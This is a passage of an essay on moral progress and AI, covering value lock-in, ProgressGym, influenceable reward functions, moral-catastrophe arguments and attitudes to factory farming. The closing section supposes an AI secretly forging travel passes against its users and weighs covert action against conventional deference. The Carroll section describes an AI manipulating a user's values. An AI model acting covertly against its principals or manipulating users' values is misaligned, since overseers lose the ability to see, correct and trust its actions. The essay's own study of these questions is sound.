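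Leach and colleagues acknowledge that word associations correspond only loosely to surveys of what people believed, and that their results cover only English. Some of the words they use to measure concern are also doubtful signs of it. Their list includes "concerning", so a neutral sentence about laws concerning paupers could raise the score for paupers.

A bigger difficulty is that writers can express concern for people they want to control. Calhoun claimed in the Senate that Southern masters looked after old and sick slaves kindly. A book that made the same claim using "blacks", one of the listed words for marginalized groups, would associate that word with care and help. So would a book by an abolitionist, and the method would count both as evidence of a wider moral circle.

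## Training machines to follow or predict moral change

A machine that learned its values in 1800 would still have applied them in 1850 unless somebody retrained it. If enough people relied on its advice, it might also have slowed the moral changes that would have exposed its errors. This danger, called value lock-in, has led some researchers to look for ways to make machines follow or even predict moral change.

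### How one period's values could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, describe an extreme case, global value lock-in. By their definition, it happens when the range of values that powerful people and institutions might end up with becomes much narrower than it is today, and it becomes very unlikely that anyone powerful will adopt values outside the narrower range. They argue that this would become feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such AI could store exact copies of minds that hold its original values and consult them about every new situation. If some of its systems drifted from those values, it could reset them or let the other copies outvote them.

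Past regimes have fallen to foreign intervention, the death of their leaders, new technology and rebellion. Similar forces helped to end slavery in Haiti, the United States and the British colonies. An institution that dominated the world and never aged could resist all these forces. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, but not that it is likely. They concede that if moral realism is true, institutions that keep doing philosophy might all arrive at similar values. To lock in a wrong like slavery, an institution would then have to stop its machines from thinking about that wrong.

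Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, fear that far less capable machines could cause a milder version of this problem. People prefer machines whose moral judgments match their own, so companies have reason to build in prevailing norms. People may then consult the machine when they might otherwise have listened to a campaigner. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to non-religious Jews who ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma. They also point to English employment law, which still contains rules made for masters and servants, partly because lawmakers built later rules on top of them.

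A machine that reflects common conduct can also make people feel less guilty about their wrongs. Patrick Henry could not justify owning slaves, but a machine trained on his neighbors' behavior might have eased his guilt by describing slaveholding as normal.

Kenward and Sinclair oppose the obvious remedy of giving machines more progressive values, arguing that engineers have no authority to choose those values for everyone. They also expect people to resent a machine that seems morally superior, though they knew of no research that had tested this directly. More recent experiments give some reason to doubt that prediction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots lastingly moved people's moral values in a chosen direction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two preregistered studies of whether such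 influence lasts for weeks and extends to opinions on policy. If people do take moral advice from machines, progressive machines could influence them more than Kenward and Sinclair expected, but so could machines that defend the status quo.

### When people and machines learn from each other

Developers could keep a machine current by retraining it on people's latest opinions, but those opinions may by then reflect the machine's own output. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes imperfect measurements and tells the machine what they believe, and the machine pools these beliefs and reports the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become overconfident.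 The machine then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

Suppose that there are N − 1 people, that the machine gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and that each person gives the machine's announcement a weight of λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group ends up confident of a wrong answer whenever:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81. Each opinion comes back from the machine weaker than it went in, so the echo fades and people eventually reach the truth through their own measurements. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the echo grows by about a fifth on every round trip and soon outweighs anything people observe for themselves.

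The threshold looks alarmingly low, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The people in the model also never talk to one another. The model assumes that there is a true answer that people can fail to reach, which a moral realist will accept more readily than an anti-realist. An anti-realist could still worry about a society in which nobody's experience of slavery can change anybody's mind.

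Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that got its opinions from them. The agents converged on a view near one extreme on all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum. However, the researchers had told the agents to trust the authority, and agents built from the same small language model may agree more easily than people do.

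Their real-world evidence comes from more than 800,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after such switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

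Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure is also only an indirect indicator of lock-in, because it tracks which subjects people bring up, and users who all write about abortion could still disagree about it as much as ever.

Even a well-behaved machine could harm people's values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that restricts its user to moral actions, so that others can count on the user to cooperate. This encourages people who are willing to cooperate if others do. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so they become more common until nobody wants the AI any more. Letting people refuse to deal with one another can prevent this, though it doesn't always. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason to study how a moral machine affects its users as well as how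 it behaves.

### Nine centuries in nine steps

*ProgressGym* was the first large attempt to train machines on moral change. It collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, laws and speeches. It then further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 separately on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models to stand in for people of those centuries.

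They then asked the models 5,104 questions. One describes a student who has missed a graded assignment and could either accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy. The answers give each model a score on each of 19 dimensions, covering moral rules, values and worldviews. To compare two models, the developers took the cosine similarity of the models' scores, as Leach and colleagues did with words.

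A second AI system, the learner, moves through the centuries and faces three tasks:

- In the following task, it learns from each century's answers and scores well if it resembles that century's model.
- In the predicting task, it scores better the more it resembles the models of later centuries.
- In the co-evolving task, it also influences a simulated population, and the score depends on how closely that population comes to resemble later centuries.

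The simplest learner retrains on the latest century's answers. The others extrapolate. For example, on an invented question about whether one person may own another, a century's model scores +1 if it prefers "no" and −1 if it prefers "yes". If three successive centuries score a, b and c, a straight line through the last two predicts 2c − b for the next century, and a quadratic curve through all three predicts 3a − 8b + 6c for the century after that. The sign of the prediction gives the answer, and its size sets how many times that answer is repeated in the learner's training, up to five.

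| Answers in three centuries | Following | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| Yes, no, no | +1 | +1 | −5 |
| No, no, yes | −1 | −3 | −11 |

If a society turns against slavery in the third century, both extrapolations predict firmer opposition. If it turned against slavery in the second century and its view has not changed since, the curve treats the lack of further change as the start of a reversal and predicts that slavery will return. If a society that opposed slavery comes to accept it, both extrapolations train the learner to accept it more strongly.

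The developers trained the learners with either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward function. They tested each combination in up to two versions, one that built on the previous century's learner and one that started afresh. The table gives the better score.

| Task and highest possible score | Training | Following | Straight line | Curve |
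|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following (8) | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| Following (8) | DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predicting (45) | RLHF | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| Predicting (45) | DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Co-evolving (45) | RLHF | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |
| Co-evolving (45) | DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Either simple following or the curve always beat the straight line. The developers took this as a hint that moral progress is complicated and a warning against trusting intuition, but they also called the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive", which seems the safer reading. With DPO, the three methods differ by only a few percent on the first two tasks. With RLHF, the curve beat simple following even at matching the present century, which is odd for a method designed to look two centuries ahead. The developers think the curve was more stable, because some learners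 lost the ability to follow instructions during repeated training. If so, the scores partly reflect which learners lost that ability.

### What the scores reward

The predicting score counts closeness to later values as progress, whether or not those values are better. If a benchmark had covered only the white South from Henry's letter to Calhoun's speech, a learner that predicted the views in the speech after reading the letter would have scored highest.

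The developers say they deliberately made no assumption about the direction of progress, to prevent misuse. This has some merit, since a team that chose the direction could build its own politics into the test and present them as history. But rewarding resemblance to later centuries already assumes that history has on the whole gone the right way. The developers also define moral progress as improvement, with the abolition of slavery as an example, but their method cannot tell such an improvement from a decline.

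*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as getting closer to a fixed moral objective with the same resources, for example by reasoning better about the same amount of information. This definition doesn't depend on dates, so a later society could do worse than an earlier one. But someone has to supply the objective, and a slaveholder could supply one that left out the people he enslaved.

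Another difficulty is that *ProgressGym*'s models of the past are not very old-fashioned. Unlike a vintage model, Llama 3 had already been trained on text about abolition before its training on medieval text began. The developers also had a modern language model clean up the historical writing and put it into modern English. A sample of the text dated 1269 opens with a modern transcriber's note about italics. The thirteenth-century model's response to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like an encyclopedia entry than something a medieval subject would say.

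A separate analysis of the original texts found that religious values peaked in the sixteenth century, around the Reformation, and fell sharply after the seventeenth. But the first set of century models gave similar answers to many moral questions regardless of period, and the developers acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They later trained a second set to try to capture those trends better. If the models barely differ from one century to the next, a learner can score well at following them without learning much about moral change.

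Nine steps are also very few. Fitting a curve to three centuries leaves only six for checking its predictions, and there is only one human history to learn from. Hundred-year steps hide most of what mattered in the history of slavery. The nineteenth-century model is trained on Calhoun and Frederick Douglass together, so the outcome of their dispute appears in the learner's data, at best, as a difference between one century and the next. The texts are overwhelmingly in English, so even a perfect learner would mainly learn how moral views changed in English-speaking countries.

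Extrapolation can also only continue trends in answers to questions people have already asked. The developers admit they don't know how extrapolation could produce a new moral concept, and they think new concepts have been a main cause of moral progress.

### A machine that changes the values it follows

A more modest aim is to keep a machine's values open to revision without predicting how they will change. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes that a language model learn a community's norms during use, by observing which behavior people punish, instead of having those norms fixed in training. Such a model would have quickly detected the change when British gentlemen began to laugh at duelists, but ten years earlier it would have learned that they despised men who refused to fight. The method can learn any norm that a community enforces, so it would also have learned the rules that slave patrols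 enforced.

The machine may also influence the people it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change from one step to the next, including in response to the machine's actions.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one +100. A machine that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A machine that instead follows the values Bob has when it starts interacting with him will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the machine may not help, because Bob would now ask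 for more conspiracy theories.

They compared eight answers to the question of whose values the machine should serve and found a serious problem with each.

| Values the machine serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Those they hold at the end | It may change them in any way that they later approve |
| Those they hold at the start | It can lock those values in |
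| Those they would have developed without it | It can't help them do better than that |
| Those they hold at each moment, provided it doesn't alter how they develop | It may be unable to do anything useful |
| Those they hold now, looking only one step ahead | It is less capable and can still influence them, as clickbait does |
| One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
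| Every set they might come to hold, acting only if all of them prefer this to inaction | It may never be able to act |

The last rule guarantees that the machine does nothing its users would consider harmful under any values they might come to hold. If a planter might become either an abolitionist or a convinced defender of slavery, the rule would prevent the machine from supporting emancipation, because as a defender he would consider it harmful. The rule based on what people would have believed without the machine depends on a history that nobody can observe. If Christopher Leslie Brown is right that British abolition was very unlikely, a machine that followed the values Britain was most likely to develop might have supported slavery for another century.

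Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case, which looks like plain manipulation, can also describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose that Bob is a planter and the machine shows him antislavery pamphlets. He hates the first one, then changes his mind and is glad to read the rest. The mathematics doesn't distinguish this case from the one with conspiracy theories, so designers must judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

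*ProgressGym*'s co-evolving task was meant to test this kind of mutual influence, but in its published pseudocode the influence runs only from the learner to the simulated population. The learner's answers change the population, but it keeps learning from the original historical models, which it has not influenced. Real developers have no record of what people would have thought without the AI system's influence.

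Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. This would stop a tyrant from changing the institution while still letting reformers do so. Engineers building such a machine in 1800 would still have had to decide who could vote and whose reflection counted. If they had copied the rules of the Virginia assembly, arguments for slavery like Calhoun's could have changed the machine's values, but petitions from enslaved people like Felix could not.

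## Common practices of today that may be judged wrong later

Engineers in 1800 could not have listed their own moral errors, and engineers today may be no more able to list theirs. Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day society is probably committing some grave wrong without recognizing it, though he doesn't try to identify the wrong.

### The case for an unnoticed wrong

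Williams, a philosopher, uses "moral catastrophe" for a wrong that does serious harm on a large scale and for which much of society shares responsibility. His rough measure of scale is a million victims a year. He gives two arguments that we are taking part in one without knowing it. The inductive argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs without recognizing them.
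2. We are in much the same position to judge our practices as they were to judge theirs.
3. Therefore we are probably committing grave wrongs without recognizing them.

He notes that the Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They recognized their moral progress without seeing how much more they had to make.

The best objection is to premise 2. Most adults in a modern democracy can vote, publish and sue, so they can protest a common practice that harms them, which enslaved people mostly could not. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* (2017) argues that nobody can show their own moral judgment is reliable without explaining how so many others went wrong, and this objection at least offers an explanation. But it doesn't cover animals, small children and people not yet born, who can't complain, or poor foreigners, who have no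 vote in the countries whose policies affect them. Williams adds that he expects the first generation to get everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

Williams explicitly assumes moral realism. An anti-realist could accept the weaker claim that we, like many of Patrick Henry's neighbors, are probably doing something we would condemn by our own standards if we looked at it properly.

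The other argument is that small chances of error add up across many judgments. Suppose we judge that 15 of our practices, including our prisons, abortion laws and response to world poverty, are not catastrophically wrong, and we are 95 percent sure of each judgment. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is mistaken.

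The result depends heavily on how confident one is in each judgment and whether the errors are independent. At 99 percent confidence in each judgment, the chance of any error falls to about 14 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the chance would be only 5 percent if the 15 judgments were all right or all wrong together, and 75 percent if no two of the errors could occur at once. Williams thinks his figures are cautious, because the real list is longer and many of the possible errors exclude one another. For example, a country can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both.

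That example also shows why engineers can't do much with the argument. It gives them a reason to distrust their machine's values, but they can't work out from it which values to change or in which direction.

### Signs that a practice is wrong

*What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (Appiah, 2010) proposes three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the case against it. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of giving moral reasons. Third, its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them, as people who ate slave-grown sugar did. The table applies these signs to the historical cases and to one practice that most people still accept.

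| Practice | Familiar objections | No moral defense | Deliberate ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in Virginia, 1773 | Yes | Mostly | Among distant buyers |
| Slavery in South Carolina, 1837 | Yes | No | Among distant buyers, and Calhoun in the Senate |
| Dueling, 1804 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Child labor in mills, 1832 | Yes | Partly | Not among parents |
| Drinking alcohol in the United States, 1900 | Yes | Mostly | Often |

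Slavery fits the signs best in Henry's time, when he pleaded inconvenience. By 1837 Calhoun was defending it on moral grounds, so an observer who relied on the signs would have become less worried about slavery just as its defenders grew more committed to it. People involved in dueling and child labor did not always avoid the facts, either. Duelists knew what a pistol did, and Samuel Coulson knew how tired his daughters were, because he shook them awake for the mill.

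Drinking is a better example than dueling. Temperance campaigners had argued against it for most of a century, while most drinkers defended it as a custom or a pleasure and avoided thinking about drunkards' families. Appiah cites Prohibition as a movement that came to look misguided. Moneylending in medieval Europe would have been another false alarm, since churchmen had condemned interest for centuries and people who paid or charged it mostly pleaded necessity.

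People can also find the signs in whatever they already oppose. Appiah's candidates for future condemnation were prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions and damage to the environment. Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* replies that abortion fits the signs most clearly. Defenders of legal abortion would answer that they do have a moral argument, that a woman has the right to decide what happens in her own body.

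*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a Substack essay that borrows Williams's title, suggests looking for victims whom society leaves outside its moral circle. This test would have identified slavery but not dueling, whose victims were gentlemen and so inside the circle. It also requires knowing who belongs in the circle, since wheat is outside it too and nobody thinks harvesting wheat is a catastrophe.

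Another approach is to forecast opinion directly. Douglas argues in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments* that if we can predict people will later accept a practice, this is evidence that it isn't wrong. By the same reasoning, predicted condemnation is evidence that a practice is wrong. Both inferences work only if the later people are better judges. A Virginian in 1773 who correctly predicted that slavery would be more accepted in the 1830s would, by this reasoning, have had evidence that it wasn't wrong.

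### Industrial animal farming

Most American pork, chicken and eggs come from large farms that confine animals indoors to keep costs down. Williams shows how much could be at stake using the example of pigs, of which Americans slaughter about a hundred million a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is morally comparable to killing a million people a year.

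Appiah's signs fit factory farming fairly well. In a passage reprinted in Kavvanah's *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), he points out that Jeremy Bentham was already objecting to the treatment of animals in the 18th century, and that people who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely offer a moral justification. Jared Piazza and colleagues found in 2015 that more than 80 percent of the reasons meat eaters gave for eating meat were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice.

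But some people defend animal farming on moral grounds. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that morality consists of rules rational agents would agree on for dealing with one another. Animals can't be parties to such an agreement, so on his view they have no direct claim on us, though cruelty to them may reveal a bad character. Other defenders accept that animals matter but think human needs matter much more. Cheap meat gives poor families protein, and many rural towns depend on the industry. Some confinement also protects animals. A farrowing crate, which holds a sow almost still, helps keep her from crushing her piglets. And an animal that lives well and dies painlessly may have lost little, since without farming it would never have lived.

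That last argument is stronger for good farms than for the cheapest ones. Calhoun also claimed that the people he enslaved were better off, but the resemblance doesn't prove the farmers wrong, because a claim that was false about people may be true about chickens. The dispute depends on what animals experience and how much that matters, and informed people still disagree about both.

### What Americans say about slaughterhouses

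*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) surveyed 1,094 American adults in October 2017. Of those with an opinion, 47.4 percent agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", more than the 15 to 42 percent Anthis had predicted. Only 32.5 percent supported a ban on animal farming, although it is hard to see how livestock farming could continue without slaughterhouses. And 97.5 percent agreed that eating animals is a personal choice, which a ban would largely take away.

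Researchers at Oklahoma State University doubted a survey finding that 47 percent of people supported banning slaughterhouses. They thought it "frankly seemed outrageous", according to Illinois Extension (2018), since more than 90 percent of Americans regularly eat meat. They repeated the question and got the same result. When they asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, about 27 percent said they had not. Counting those people as opponents reduced support to 34 percent. The researchers still thought this too high, partly because earlier questions about discomfort with the food industry had put people in a sympathetic mood.

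*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found 49.1 percent support in 2021 and no significant trend in overall opposition to animal farming since 2017. The result is therefore easy to reproduce, but that doesn't show what people meant by their answers. When other researchers changed the question, support fell sharply. The table gives percentages of all respondents, including those with no opinion.

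| Question | Support |
|---|---|
| "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" (2017) | 43% |
| The same statement in another survey (2019) | 26% |
| The statement with "and will stop eating meat" added (2019) | 18% |
| A proposed law, with a definition and arguments on both sides (2022) | 20% |
| The same law, with a request to explain the answer (2022) | 8% |

The fall from 43 to 26 percent doesn't mean that people changed their minds, because the samples differ and many more people gave no opinion in the 2019 survey. Comparisons within each year are more informative. A larger survey of 2,698 people in 2022, which also asked for reasons, found 16 percent support for a ban on slaughterhouses. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) lists six rounds of the original survey up to 2025, which have also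 used the reverse statement, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses".

Opposition to particular methods is much stronger. *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, a survey by Polanco for the advocacy research group Faunalytics, found that 82 to 85 percent of Americans opposed close confinement and the killing of male chicks. Many people don't know about such methods. In a British poll from the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation, which campaigns on the subject, 55 percent had never heard of farrowing crates. After reading an explanation, 51 percent wanted them banned. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that people who knew more about factory farming were more opposed to it, although this may be because people who already object to it are more likely to read about it.

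### What a learner would make of this

A system that learned only from purchases would infer that Americans like factory farming, or at least don't mind it. With nine in ten people eating meat, the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1 gives eating it a value at least 2.20 higher than abstaining. Americans would therefore appear to like meat more than the men in the strict town appeared to like dueling.

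If an AI system learned only from survey answers, its conclusions would depend on how the questions were written. It might find the country almost evenly split on banning slaughterhouses, or find that fewer than one person in ten wanted a ban.

With both kinds of data, the learner would notice a conflict, much like the one between what people click on and what they say they want to see. It would then need to explain the conflict, and several explanations fit:

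- Shoppers may be weak-willed and buy what they think is wrong.
- They may be misinformed. In the 2017 survey, 75.4 percent said that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, which can't be true of most American purchases.
- They may think that one shopper makes no difference and prefer a rule that binds everyone, as a mill parent might have supported a ban on child labor.
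- They may dislike cruelty, want meat, and have given the survey an answer that cost them nothing.

Votes help show what people value because they have consequences. In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters supported a law against selling eggs from caged hens, though many of them must have been buying such eggs. In 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming. People seem willing to pay something to treat animals better, but much less willing to give up cheap meat. An AI system that reached this conclusion would have described the public accurately, but it would not have learned whether the public is right.

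None of these data come from the animals. In experiments, hens about to lay will push open weighted doors to reach a nest, so an AI system could infer some of their preferences from their behavior. Under Russell's plan to count everyone a machine's actions affect, a designer would then have to decide whether "everyone" includes hens.

### How language models treat harm to animals

Language models have already learned some of the public's distinctions between animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that discriminate by species. The models usually recognized such statements but seldom condemned them. In longer texts, they often rationalized harm to farmed animals but refused to do the same for other animals. The models seem to have absorbed this pattern from human custom, since pigs and dogs differ much less in their capacity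 to suffer than in how people use them.

The models' answers only partly matched public opinion, however. The models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but more often chose to save one human over several animals. When the researchers described an animal as more mentally capable than a human, the models tended to favor the animal. This resembles a principle of favoring the more mentally capable individual, which most people would reject if it were applied to disabled humans.

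In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 4,000 questions, some taken from Reddit and others built from combinations of animals and situations. The risk that answers would encourage harm differed widely between models and between kinds of animal. Using other language models to grade the answers made the test practical, but the graders were trained on much the same writing as the models they graded and could miss the same problems.

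### Child labor today

The moral case against child labor is already widely accepted. Every member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has ratified its convention against the worst forms of child labor. In 2015 the world promised to end all child labor by 2025, according to UNICEF and ILO's *Child Labour Global Estimates 2024* (2025). Yet nearly 138 million children were still in child labor in 2024, about 54 million of them in hazardous work, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025).

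The number of children in child labor has fallen from 246 million in 2000, but progress would have to be 11 times faster to end child labor within five years. About 61 percent of cases are in agriculture. In sub-Saharan Africa, 22 percent of children are in child labor, slightly more than the share of American children counted as workers in the 1900 census, though the definitions and ages differ.

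An AI system that learned from conduct in the regions worst affected by child labor would learn from much the same behavior as it would have in America in 1900. A system that learned from laws and public statements would rightly condemn child labor but might give poor advice to a family that depends on a child's wages. UNICEF and the ILO call for child benefits and decent jobs for adults as well as enforcement of child labor laws.

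### Questioning present taboos

Campaigners have argued openly against factory farming for decades, so their case appears in models' training data. A wrong that people are not allowed to discuss would be harder to detect. In an informal test, three Claude models and two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, tried to name present-day taboos that might deserve questioning. The prompt gave the example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689. It specified taboos on discussion and excluded views that any large group already holds openly.

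In ten runs each, the models often named genuine taboos, although their developers had trained them to avoid giving offense. GPT-4o did worst. The models also named some false taboos. With an earlier version of the prompt, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 claimed it was taboo to say that a relationship with a person can be deeper than one with a dog.

One person scored the answers, based partly on whether they would feel comfortable posting the forbidden opinion in public. The models may also have been repeating lists of taboos from their training data. The main limitation is that naming a taboo is much easier than judging whether it is justified. Some taboos protect mistaken beliefs, and others exist because people saw the great harm an idea led to. A model trained in South Carolina in 1850 could have named the taboo on abolitionist talk and still described it as wise.

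### Deferring to the age or acting against it

Developers have begun to write down what a model should do if it reaches an unusual moral conclusion. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes that Claude's ethics will not be limited by the mistakes of its time, and includes the interests of nonhuman beings among the things Claude should weigh. But Anthropic also wants Claude to keep a strong default of behaving conventionally, and to treat a serious conflict between its reasoning and widely shared values as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Claude may still explore such conclusions in discussion, and may openly refuse to help with something it thinks is seriously unethical. In a 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue goals of their own, including enforcing morality.

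Following these rules would have caused serious harm in 1850. A machine in Charleston that behaved conventionally would have set auction prices for enslaved families. If it had acted on its own conclusions instead, it might have forged travel passes to help them escape, and most people today would be glad if it had.

A machine can assign as much confidence to a wrong moral conclusion as to a right one. In the 1850s the Virginia writer George Fitzhugh concluded from the misery of free workers that slavery would be good for white laborers too. In the early twentieth century many educated Americans thought eugenics was moral progress, and doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under state laws. Williams wants societies to become flexible enough to correct their errors quickly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) makes the related objection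 that a flexible society can also adopt a terrible new idea quickly.

Williams's best reply uses the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He thinks that even people who favored slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. The same reasoning counts against an AI system that locks in the values of its time or irreversibly imposes its own moral discoveries.

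Open argument and refusal are safer than secret action because people can examine the machine's reasons and overrule it, but they can still do harm. A clerk in Charleston who refused to price an enslaved family would have inconvenienced one auctioneer. If every widely used model refused to help livestock farmers, a few companies would have imposed part of a ban that Swiss voters had rejected. A model that truthfully tells shoppers how a farm keeps its hens, and argues its view when they ask, leaves more of the decision to them. But in 1850, the same restraint would have left people enslaved until their owners changed their minds.
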